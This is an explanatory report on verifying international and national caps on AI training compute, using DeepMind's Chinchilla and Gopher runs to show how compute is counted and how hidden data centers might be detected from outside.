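# Verifying compute caps on large-scale neural network training, with the Chinchilla run as an example

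## What a compute cap is and what verifying one requires

A compute cap is a rule that forbids training an AI model with more than a stated amount of computation, or requires official approval to do so. The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers, the format computers use for most numbers that are not whole. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it.

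Verifying a compute cap means establishing, from outside the company or country that does the training, that no run exceeded it. Much of the later work on verification builds on Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The title refers to Chinchilla, a language model that the AI company DeepMind trained with roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP and presented in 2022.

### Training a large model

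A neural network consists of a long list of numbers, its weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. In a language model, the input is text and the output is an estimate of what comes next. Training starts from random weights. The computer runs a batch of examples through the network, measures the error in the outputs, and calculates which small change to each weight would reduce that error. These changes form the gradient, and applying them once to all the weights is a gradient step. A large run repeats this thousands or millions of times. The total number of operations therefore grows with both the size of the network and the amount of data.

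Large models are trained on AI chips, which are data-center processors built for neural networks, such as NVIDIA's H100 or Google's TPU. The weights of a large model do not fit in one chip's memory, so the developer splits them across multiple chips, which must exchange results at every step. The chips therefore normally sit close together, connected by links much faster than those of a gaming card, and run in sync for weeks or months.

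An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s at its peak, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that, a share called the utilisation. At that utilisation, a thousand H100s perform 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP a day. They would take a month to perform 10^24 FLOP and nearly eight years to perform 10^26, so a developer who wants to perform 10^26 FLOP in a month needs 100,000 H100s.

A powerful model is easiest to detect while it is being trained. After training, the model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Running it to produce outputs (inference) requires far less communication between chips than training, so more modest hardware is enough.

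### Why rules attach to compute

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a verifier can account for chips with less intrusion than for the other ingredients of training, which a regulator could in principle limit instead. This is because data and algorithms take up almost no physical space and electricity has many other uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the properties that make compute attractive to regulators: large runs need buildings and power that outsiders can detect, governments can deny access to the chips, and FLOP can be counted.

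The denial works because so few firms supply the industry. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC fabricates nearly all advanced logic, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory. A training run's compute is also known beforehand, so a rule can apply before the model exists. According to the recitals of the EU's AI Act, which the law firm Pinsent Masons discusses, a developer should know before training ends that a model will cross the compute threshold, because runs of this size take considerable planning.

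These points suggest that compute can be counted. Whether it is the right thing to count depends on how well it tracks what a model can do, and the case for that is weaker. More training compute has generally meant more capable models, but Shavit concedes that nobody can yet reliably predict particular capabilities from it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continues, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP to reach now will take 10^24 in about two years, and a fixed cap will permit more dangerous models every year.

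Proposals differ on how to respond to this. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants superintelligence postponed, would also restrict research on AI algorithms, which is far more intrusive than counting chips. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone can enforce a fixed cap indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the frontier and give others time to prepare defences before the same capabilities become cheap. This second aim makes the verifier's job much easier, because the threshold can rise with the frontier instead of falling to cover ever smaller clusters.

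### Thresholds in law and in proposals

The EU, California and the US federal government have each set compute thresholds for AI training, but these are not caps, because none of them forbids a training run, whatever its size. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to *Article 51* as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. The presumption brings extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, and the Commission can change the threshold. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies above 10^26 operations, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). It requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.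 US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which also set a threshold of 10^26 operations, required reports to the government until it was revoked in January 2025.

Compute caps exist only as proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that four include a numerical cap: Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, a "pause button" scheme by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025).

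| Rule | Status | Duties, approval or monitoring above | Training forbidden above |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | law | 10^25 FLOP | no ban |
| California SB 53 | law | 10^26 | no ban |
| US Executive Order 14110 | revoked January 2025 | 10^26 | no ban |
| Scher and colleagues | proposal | 10^22 | 10^24; 10^23 for further training of existing models |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | proposal | none given | 10^25 |
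| Miotti and colleagues | proposal | 10^25 | 10^27 |
| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* | proposal | 10^25 | 10^27 |

The thresholds of the proposed bans span a factor of a thousand, which greatly changes the verifier's task. Completing a run of 10^27 FLOP in one month takes a million H100s, and a site that large is too big to overlook. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes a thousand H100s for a month, or about 80 for a year. Chinchilla would have been legal under all the proposed bans, though Scher and colleagues would have required approval and monitoring. Their ban would rule out new runs on the scale of models they considered near the frontier in 2025, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which they estimate took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. They deliberately chose a low threshold because, they argue, nobody knows at what scale the danger begins, and guessing too high could be fatal.

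A limit on total FLOP does little to stop an operator that can run unmonitored chips indefinitely. Three of the four proposals therefore also limit computing power, measured in FLOP/s. Scher and colleagues would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take almost five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where training is banned, but only 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where it requires approval, so the lower threshold would be much harder to enforce. Miotti and colleagues set their prohibition at 10^19 FLOP/s, equal to 10,000 H100s at peak, and Aguirre sets his at 10^20 FLOP/s, equal to 100,000. Both would require licensing from a hundredth of their limit.

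The same number also covers different compute in different rows. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run. For distilled models, which are small models trained on the outputs of a larger one, *Keep the Future Human* also counts the larger model's compute.

Every existing regime relies on developers' self-reported figures. Ansari looked at the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found no independent technical means of checking that a reported figure is accurate or that a developer has reported all its runs. A transparency law can still work if some reports are inaccurate or incomplete, but under a cap, a developer could use a false figure to hide a violation.

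### The operator and the verifier

Shavit frames the problem as one between two parties. The operator, which Shavit calls the "Prover", owns or uses the chips and wants to show that it has kept to the rule. The verifier, which could be a regulator, a foreign state or an international body, wants to know whether it has. The operator is what computer scientists call a covert adversary, meaning that it may gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant afterwards.

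That assumption excludes an operator who expels the inspectors and trains in the open, since checks could then only alert others. Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as a financial auditor would. The assumption also means that the checks can be imperfect, as long as the detection probability, the chance of revealing a violation that took place, is high enough that cheating isn't worth the risk. Shavit's worked examples aim for 90% within 30 days of the end of a run.

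Verifying a compute cap is difficult because the verifier has to show that no forbidden run took place. Permitted and forbidden runs use the same machines and may differ only in code, data and duration. Shavit compares these machines to uranium centrifuges, which can make reactor fuel or, if run for longer and in a different configuration, bomb material. Testing the models that a company sells would not help much, since the company can keep a forbidden model private. No operator will open its files to a rival's inspectors, because the rival would like to steal the weights, data and code.

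A verifier can rule out a large secret training run by confirming what work the chips did and that this work used all the computation they could have delivered.

How hard a cap is to verify depends greatly on who the parties are. A national regulator can demand a company's records, and a company caught lying faces fines or prosecution. Under a treaty between states, the verifier has only the access rights the treaty grants, and the operator may be a government with professional hackers and perhaps some influence over chipmakers. A government can also press several companies to lend a few chips each to one run, so that an audit of any single company finds little.

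States have accepted intrusive checks before. Under the START treaties, Russia let American inspectors examine randomly chosen missiles in return for the same assurance about American ones. But Shavit also concludes from the history of arms control that the most stringent measures can make states less likely to comply at all. Scher and colleagues expect that in any agreement between the United States and China, each side would be deeply suspicious and assume that the other has hidden chips. They conclude that voluntary declarations will not be enough.

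### Declared chips and hidden chips

The verifier must show that the declared clusters (the groups of linked chips that the operator has reported) did nothing forbidden, and that no large undeclared cluster exists. Baker and colleagues divide the first requirement into three parts. The operator must have described each reported use accurately, the reported work must comply with the rule, and the declared chips must not have run any other large job.

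A verification regime is about as strong as its weakest part, because a sensible cheater will go where detection is least likely. Suppose the checks would detect a forbidden run on declared chips 95% of the time, but one on hidden chips only 30% of the time. The operator would then build a hidden cluster, so the regime's real detection probability is 30%, and better logging on the declared chips would not raise it.

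Baker and colleagues point out that an operator might stay just below the limit in each half but exceed it when the two are combined. They propose leaving a margin, for instance by setting the threshold for each half at 50% of the real one. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as caps are lowered, since small facilities look like ordinary buildings.

Baker and colleagues design their techniques for thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Two thousand H100s deliver about 4 × 10^24 FLOP over two months, so a ban at 10^24 FLOP falls below the scale they aim to cover.

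### Shavit's design in outline

Shavit proposes measures in three places. On each chip, firmware (built-in control software) would copy the part of the model in the chip's memory at random moments. It would keep a hash of this weight snapshot, a short fingerprint that commits the operator to the content without revealing it. At the data center, the operator would keep a training transcript of every run, containing the code and settings, the data in order, and checkpoints (copies of the whole model's weights saved during training). For any snapshot, the operator would have to produce the transcript that led to it, and the verifier would test the transcript by replay, repeating short segments to see whether they give the recorded result. Along the supply chain, an international body would maintain a register of who owns each chip, and the verifier would draw a random sample from it for physical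 inspection. The measures depend on each other, because the verifier can't interpret a snapshot without a transcript, and even a perfect log doesn't help if the chips used for the run were never registered.

Shavit acknowledges that this system would not cover small training runs or consumer GPUs, the graphics cards in personal computers. This is partly by choice, because policing them would mean monitoring what private citizens do on their own machines. The system also cannot control copied weights, so if one forbidden run escapes, the resulting model can spread undetected. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already been sold by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and governments may never locate some of them. Because of these chips and consumer hardware, the system cannot guarantee detection of runs below a certain size.

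Even chips that the verifier knows about can go unmonitored. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and in 2023 Shavit saw no straightforward way for firmware to tell these jobs from training. Until someone finds one, some chips have to be exempt from logging, and the guarantee covers only the chips that the operator agrees to have monitored.

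## Counting the compute of a training run: Chinchilla worked through

DeepMind built Chinchilla to test a prediction about how best to use a fixed amount of compute. A developer can use it to train a large model on little data or a smaller model on more, and until 2022 most developers chose the large model. To find a better balance, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models with between about 70 million and 16 billion parameters (weights) and measured how well each predicted text (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022). They concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate, and that the largest models of the day were much too big for the compute used to train them.

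One of those models was DeepMind's own Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the words and word fragments into which software splits text. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have 40 to 70 billion parameters. They built Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

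Hoffmann and colleagues published the dimensions of the network, the mixture of data and the batch sizes, which imply a run of between 620,000 and 700,000 gradient steps. They reported using two generations of Google's TPU chips, v3 and v4, but not how many chips they used or for how long. An outsider can therefore count Chinchilla's compute from the model but not from the hardware, whereas both counts are possible for Gopher.

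### Counting from the model

Nearly all the work of training a language model consists of multiplying numbers by weights and adding up the results. When a token passes forward through the network, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a network with N weights performs about 2N FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how the weights should change, takes about twice as much: one round of the same size to find how the error depends on each weight, and another to carry the error back to the layer before. That adds 4N. Training on one token therefore takes about 6N FLOP, and training on D tokens takes

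C ≈ 6ND.

For Chinchilla this gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) = 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP.

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), uses the same reasoning. It leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the same passage, because this typically took less than 10% of the total compute. Researchers still use the formula. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses it instead of measured chip time because the true figure varies with how programmers implement the model.

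Hoffmann and colleagues also counted the operations one by one. For six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, their count was between 1% below and 10% above 6ND. Applying their list of operations to Chinchilla's dimensions, with passages of 2,048 tokens as for Gopher, gives 5.68 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 3% below the formula. This is probably because the list omits the weights that encode the distance between tokens. The matrices on the list contain only about 65 billion weights, and one more matrix in each layer would bring the total to 70 billion.

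The formula is accurate to within a few percent for a model like Chinchilla, but less accurate for some others. Attention's share of the compute grows with the length of the passage. It was about 4% for Chinchilla at 2,048 tokens, but at 49,000 tokens it would be half, and 6ND would miss that half. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only part of the network, so N has to be the number of weights each token uses. Using the total number of weights would overstate the compute, perhaps many times over.

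D is easier to get wrong than N because it is the number of tokens the model processed, including repeats, not the size of the data set. DeepMind's data set held about 2.35 trillion tokens. Gopher's training used less than 13% of them, while Chinchilla's went through the Wikipedia part 3.4 times.

Even published values of D can be badly inconsistent. Hoffmann and colleagues say that Google's LaMDA, a model with 137 billion parameters, trained on 168 billion tokens. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), published three months later, lists 674 billion. The formula gives 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP with the first figure and 5.5 × 10^23 with the second.

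### Counting from the chips

The other method ignores the model and asks how much work the machines did:

C = number of chips × running time × peak rate per chip × utilisation.

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports that Gopher ran on 4,096 TPUv3 chips for 920 hours in November and December 2020. The paper gives the hours to estimate the run's carbon emissions, along with a power draw of 283 watts per chip and a building overhead of 8%. Together these figures imply about 1.25 megawatts for 38 days.

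The run used 1.36 × 10^10 chip-seconds. Rae and colleagues put the total compute at 6.31 × 10^23 FLOP, so each chip averaged 46.5 trillion FLOP/s. Dividing that by the chip's peak rate would give the utilisation, but this method requires knowing the total compute. Someone who doesn't know it has to estimate the utilisation, which depends on engineering details inside the run.

During Gopher's training, the chips spent 51% of their time on the main matrix multiplications, 17% on repeating earlier calculations, and 16% on splitting the model across chips and the delays this causes, according to Rae and colleagues. Those shares apply to the part of the run with the larger batch size. With the smaller batches used earlier, the share of time lost to some of these delays was about twice as high, so utilisation changed during the run. If an outsider knew the chips, the hours and the peak rate, but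 could only narrow utilisation to between 30% and 50%, their highest estimate of the run's compute would be two-thirds above their lowest.

An outsider lacks every input for Chinchilla. The number of chips and the running time are unpublished, the peak rate depends on the unknown mix of v3 and v4 chips, and the utilisation is a guess. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), which compares models by their training compute, relies on private correspondence for the FLOP counts of Chinchilla and Gopher, and gives no figure for GPT-4.

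If DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on Gopher's 4,096 chips at the same pace, the run would have taken about 46 days, but the published facts are equally consistent with twice as many chips for half as long. On H100s at 40% utilisation, Chinchilla would take about 17,000 chip-days, or 17 days on a thousand chips. Shavit gives only 6,670 chip-days because he assumes that chips always run at their peak rate. He assumes this to be cautious, since a forbidden run that needs fewer chips is harder to find and the verifier should plan for the hardest case.

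### Why the counts disagree

Researchers have published several compute counts for the Chinchilla and Gopher runs, and readers can calculate others from the models' published dimensions. The counts agree well for Chinchilla but badly for Gopher.

| Count, in units of 10^23 FLOP | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| 6ND, from the reported size and data | 5.88 | 5.04 |
| List of operations by Hoffmann and colleagues, applied to the reported dimensions | 5.68 | 4.75 |
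| *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* | 5.63 | 5.46 |
| Budget stated by Hoffmann and colleagues | 5.76 | 5.76 |
| Rae and colleagues, including repeated calculations | none | 6.31 |

The highest figure for Gopher is a third above the lowest, mostly because its definition of compute includes repeated calculations. Gopher's chips did not have enough memory to keep all the intermediate results of the forward pass, so they discarded some and calculated them again for the backward pass. This amounts to a second forward pass and raises the work per token from the equivalent of three forward passes to four, which is the 33% that Rae and colleagues say they included. Without it, their figure falls to 4.73 × 10^23, almost exactly what the list of operations gives.

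The figure in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* is 6ND with 325 billion tokens instead of 300 billion. The 5.76 × 10^23 is harder to explain. Hoffmann and colleagues say they calculated it slightly more accurately than Rae and colleagues did, but their own list of operations gives a much lower figure for Gopher. Shavit uses 5.76 × 10^23 for Chinchilla, for which it happens to be about right. The two models did not have quite the same budget, since either method, applied to both, gives Chinchilla 17% to 20% more compute.

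A cap of 6 × 10^23 FLOP would have made Gopher legal by four of these counts and illegal by the fifth. The rule therefore has to state whether it limits the operations the chips performed, which a count from the chips gives, or the operations the model mathematically required, which 6ND gives. Limiting the chips' operations is better for verification, because the verifier wants to account for everything the chips did. Leaving out repeated calculations, which were a quarter of the work in Gopher's case, makes this harder.

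An error of this size usually matters very little when deciding whether a run broke the cap. The proposed thresholds lie a factor of ten or more apart, and every count of Chinchilla's compute in the table falls between 10^23 and 10^24. Shavit adds that a model's error falls only slowly as compute grows, so failing to detect a run that used less than twice the limit may have limited consequences. A cautious regulator can set the legal limit somewhat below the level it fears.

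The same error matters much more when the verifier tries to show that declared runs account for all the work a cluster did. A cluster of 100,000 H100s performs about 10^26 FLOP a month. If 30% of that is unexplained because the utilisation is uncertain, the gap could hold about 50 training runs the size of Chinchilla's. So the verifier needs the operator's records of what slowed the chips down, as well as the model size and token count.

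The finished model only partly helps check those records. An inspector with the file can count the weights to confirm N, but not the number of training tokens, because a network with 70 billion weights has the same shape after 300 billion tokens as after 1.4 trillion. Size alone is also a poor guide to compute. Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla, and a limit on model size would have restricted Gopher but not Chinchilla, the stronger model.

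### What counts towards the cap

A training run's compute can be counted only once the rule defines where the run begins and ends. DeepMind used the results of the 400-odd smaller models to decide how large to make Chinchilla. In one set of experiments, Hoffmann and colleagues trained some of these models at nine fixed compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. About 200 runs at the largest budget would have used as much compute as Chinchilla's final run. They trained other models outside these budgets and do not list the number of tokens for every run, so the total compute for the smaller models is unknown, but it could have been substantial compared with the final run's.

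It seems more workable to apply the cap to each model than to count the preliminary experiments toward Chinchilla's total. Chinchilla owes its quality to those experiments, but none of their weights went into it, and any developer who reads the paper can use its findings without repeating the work. Counting the experiments would also require defining a research project, which an operator could divide up as it liked. The operator would still have to declare the experiments, because the verifier will find their chip time in the logs and need an explanation for it.

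Failed runs should be treated the same way. When a run crashes and restarts from its last checkpoint, the chips repeat the steps done since that checkpoint, and this extra work can't be detected from the final weights. A count from the chips includes it, but 6ND does not. Rae and colleagues call their figure for Gopher a lower bound partly because it omits the compute lost to interruptions and used in development. Their evaluations of Gopher took only 4.7 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1% of the training compute.

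Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower set of data, changes the weights, so there is a stronger case for counting it. *Inverse Scaling* leaves it out because it is hard to estimate and used only a small fraction of the compute for the models compared. Estimating it is hard partly because the factor of six no longer holds when developers adjust only some of the weights. Rae and colleagues tried training only the final 40% of Gopher's layers. The forward pass still takes 2N, but the backward pass covers only 40% of the network and takes 1.6N, so the total is 3.6N, or 60% of full training.

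Reinforcement learning makes the omission more serious. The model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP, and training on it takes another 6N. If the model is trained on every token it generates, generation makes up a quarter of the total. If it generates ten tokens for each one it is trained on, generation takes 20N FLOP for every 6N of training, and a rule that counts only gradient steps misses more than three-quarters of the compute. Generation is physically the same as inference, so a rule that exempts inference would also exempt this generation unless it included an exception.

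Synthetic data, text that one model writes for another to learn from, raises a similar question. The computation that generated it happened before the run began, possibly at another company. A verifier can use chip logs to establish how many operations a cluster performed, but not where the training text came from. A rule that counts the computation behind synthetic data therefore also needs records of the data's origin.

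In distillation, the larger model, or teacher, may have to process every token that the smaller one, or student, learns from. Rae and colleagues used a teacher with 7.1 billion parameters to train a student with 1.4 billion. By the reasoning above, the teacher uses about 14 billion FLOP per token and the student about 8 billion, so the teacher accounts for most of the run's compute even though the run produces only the student. Training the teacher had already taken 1.28 × 10^22 FLOP, about five times as much as training a model of the student's size from scratch.

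The student gained little from its teacher. Its perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, was 28.6, compared with 29.5 for a model of the same size trained without a teacher and 21.7 for the teacher itself. On that evidence, a rule that ignored the teacher's compute would not have missed much in 2021. But the better a student learns, the more misleading it is to count only the student's compute, and Ansari lists distillation among the techniques developers might use to get around existing thresholds. Developers can also enlarge a trained model and keep training it. Rae and colleagues doubled a model from 4.5 to 9 billion parameters and saved just under 40% of the training steps.

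SB 53, *Keep the Future Human* and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues use different definitions of which compute counts toward a training run. Broad definitions leave fewer gaps, but they rely more on the operator's paperwork and less on what the verifier can measure.

Finally, the rule has to define what counts as one operation. Chinchilla's chips ran the forward and backward passes in a 16-bit format, while DeepMind kept a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights. The H100's 10^15 FLOP/s is its rate for 16-bit numbers, and it performs roughly twice as many operations per second in 8-bit formats. A verifier who doesn't know which format a run used can therefore misjudge its compute by a factor of two. A rule can count every operation equally, whatever its precision, or convert them all to 16-bit equivalents. If it mentions only floating-point operations, it doesn't cover training in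 whole-number formats.

### How well compute tracks capability

Suppose a regulator had wanted to prevent models as capable as Gopher and had set the cap at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, well below every count of Gopher's compute. The Chinchilla results suggest that this cap would have stopped preventing such models as soon as those results were published.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula for a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token:

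L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

The 1.69 is the loss from the part of text that no model could predict. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training data grows. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Most of Gopher's avoidable loss comes from the third term, because it was trained on too little data for its size.

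By the same formula, a model with 35 billion parameters trained on 700 billion tokens would have matched Gopher. Training it would take 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than a third of Gopher's compute and within the imagined cap. The exact ratio is uncertain, because Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to find the best balance, and the one behind this formula differed most from the other two. Still, the gain came from knowing how to divide the compute between parameters and tokens. Doubling Chinchilla's compute would lower its predicted loss by only 0.02, less than half its improvement over Gopher.

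Improvements of this kind are called algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in required compute. At that rate, training a model as good as Chinchilla would take about 4 × 10^21 FLOP by late 2026. Sixteen H100s, the largest group of chips that their draft treaty would leave outside monitored facilities, could do that in eight days. This is an extrapolation from an average, and the rate for any particular capability may be very different. But if it is even roughly right, a fixed cap cannot hold back a fixed level of capability for long, even with better verification.

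Meanwhile, Ansari reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months, growing 350-million-fold over 13 years. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP for this reason. But weaker hardware also becomes enough to build the models a threshold was meant to cover, which is a reason to lower a cap. Which reason matters more depends on the aim. The EU wants to single out the most advanced models, whereas the draft treaty is meant to keep a dangerous level of capability out of reach.

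Shavit's case for regulating compute is that many recent breakthroughs came from larger models or more data, that some abilities seem to appear only at the largest scales, and that leading companies keep spending more on compute, presumably because they expect a return. He accepts that developers can often reach a single narrow capability with much less compute, and that researchers disagree intensely about how long large-scale training will remain necessary. If new dangers appear first in the largest runs, a cap can delay them but not prevent them permanently.

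Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that this isn't enough for a lasting halt, because progress would continue through better data and algorithms. On this point he cites both Sara Hooker, who criticizes compute thresholds, and Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who defend them. In practice, they disagree about whether a measure with this weakness is still worth using. Such a measure is more defensible as a way to select models for closer examination, where a mistake means unnecessary paperwork or a missed inspection, than as the only barrier to a dangerous capability.

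A cap might also slow the algorithmic progress that undermines it, if researchers need large runs to make discoveries. The evidence is mixed. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the innovations used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations had required fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size.

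On the other hand, he reports that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and that a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on scale. The benefit of the Chinchilla result also depends on scale. At 10^21 FLOP, the older guidance recommended a model 1.6 times the size that Hoffmann and colleagues considered best, which is a fairly small mistake. At Gopher's budget, DeepMind had built a model four times too large, and correcting that brought a much larger gain. Under a strict cap, some discoveries would therefore bring smaller gains than they do at the frontier, and others would be hard to confirm without a run large enough to be detected. According to Scher, nobody has publicly established how much compute limits frontier research.

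## What can be seen from outside a data center

Before a verifier can count the compute of a training run, it has to know where the chips are. If an operator has not declared them, the verifier must look for evidence available outside the data center, such as heat, power use, paperwork and accounts from people who work there. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) classes most ways of collecting such evidence as "national technical means", an arms-control term for checks that a state can make without permission from the state it suspects.

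Smaller data centers give off weaker signs that can be detected from outside, so how much these signs help verify a compute cap depends on how many chips an operator needs to break it.

### Cooling equipment and heat

An AI chip turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually sits outside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research organisation compiles its public catalogue of AI data centers, lists three features that together distinguish such a site from a warehouse or factory: rectangular cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

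The cooling equipment also gives a rough idea of how much computing goes on inside. Epoch's analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and fans, and measure the fans. They calculate the cooling capacity with a formula fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, and use it to estimate the power the computers draw. They then infer which chips the site probably holds from its owner and opening date, and convert the power into a number of chips. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. The water flow stated in a permit implies about 212 MW.

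Most estimates are less exact. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its model's results ranged from 77% to 118% of that figure, but the analysts had tuned the model on some of the same data. They think its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Misidentifying the equipment causes much larger errors. They once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

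Even a rough estimate of a site's chip count can put a ceiling on the computation it could have done. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs 289 days to perform 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. If it holds 1.4 times as many, it still needs about 206 days, so a verifier could rule out a run of this size there in the past six months.

Koopmanschap and Barten studied how the cooling equipment differs at smaller sites. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Such equipment is unusual for a building of that size. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, and the towers on smaller buildings tend to be compact rooftop models.

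Air-cooled chillers of the same kind used by hospitals, hotels and supermarkets can cool a data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 1 MW. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre shipping container, cooled by the kind of air conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings. Aerial photographs are sharper than satellite images, but they show the same exterior, and a state can close its airspace.

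Some large sites are hard to recognise even though nobody is hiding them. Epoch's analysts point out that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. They expect this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

Thermal images help show whether the equipment is running. In December 2025 the satellite company SatVu (2025) released a 3.5-metre-resolution thermal image showing cooling systems and substations operating at a large site in Rockdale, Texas. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone flight in March 2026 over a 50 MW data center building that had reportedly started up the previous October. The building's rooftop cooling was complete, but thermal images showed that the cooling was not operating.

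Both companies sell this kind of monitoring, so their examples are probably favourable. The Rockdale site also shows a limit of the method. It belongs to a bitcoin-mining company, and its heat looks much like that of an AI data center even though its machines do entirely different work.

### Electricity, paperwork and informants

A data center draws power at a nearly constant rate day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A verifier with access to a utility's records could search them for this pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that this would narrow the search enough. They cite a 2023 estimate, probably an undercount, that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide drew more than 10 MW. Aluminium smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run around the clock, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of about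 75 MW.

Smaller loads are even less distinctive. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers draw more than 0.1 MW, the power needed for about 100 H100-equivalents. Many other businesses with refrigeration or telecoms equipment also draw that much. In a hostile state, the utility may refuse to cooperate, and an operator with its own power plant may not appear in the utility's records.

Wasil and colleagues suggest that a verifier could estimate how many FLOP a site has performed from its energy use. This works only if the verifier knows which chips the site uses. Training Gopher on Google's TPUv3 chips used about 1,150 megawatt-hours. Chinchilla took nearly the same amount of compute, but training it on H100s at 40% utilisation, drawing one kilowatt each, would use about 400 megawatt-hours. A verifier who assumed the wrong generation of chip could therefore misjudge the compute by a factor of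 two or three.

Paperwork can reveal a data center before it is built. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centers normally need an air-quality permit, and the application may list every generator and include blueprints. Companies also disclose a good deal in announcements and reports to investors. For one OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI found six sources on power capacity, which put each building at between 139 and 190 MW.

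A permit describes what a developer plans to build, and the plan may change. Many local governments do not publish permits online, and developers often apply under another name. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, by Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, gives the example of Meta using a holding company called Wildcat LLC. A state that wanted to hide a site would presumably publish nothing about it.

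Informants can report what cameras can't show, including what the chips are used for. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists whistleblower protection as one of four ways to check on AI developers, alongside audits and technical measures in software and hardware. Wasil and colleagues point to the reward scheme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million from a $415 million settlement.

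That scheme relies on courts to protect the informant from the employer. An engineer at a secret government site might face prison for informing, and the government could cut staff off from outside contact. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors regularly interview employees in person. This would help only with people the inspectors already know about, and a small site employs few people.

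Network traffic and machine noise are less useful for a search. The heavy traffic between the chips in a training run stays on the site's internal network, so little of it is detectable from outside. Sensors can pick up vibration and noise from cooling machinery, even underground, but they have to be close to the site. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion.

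### How well searches have worked

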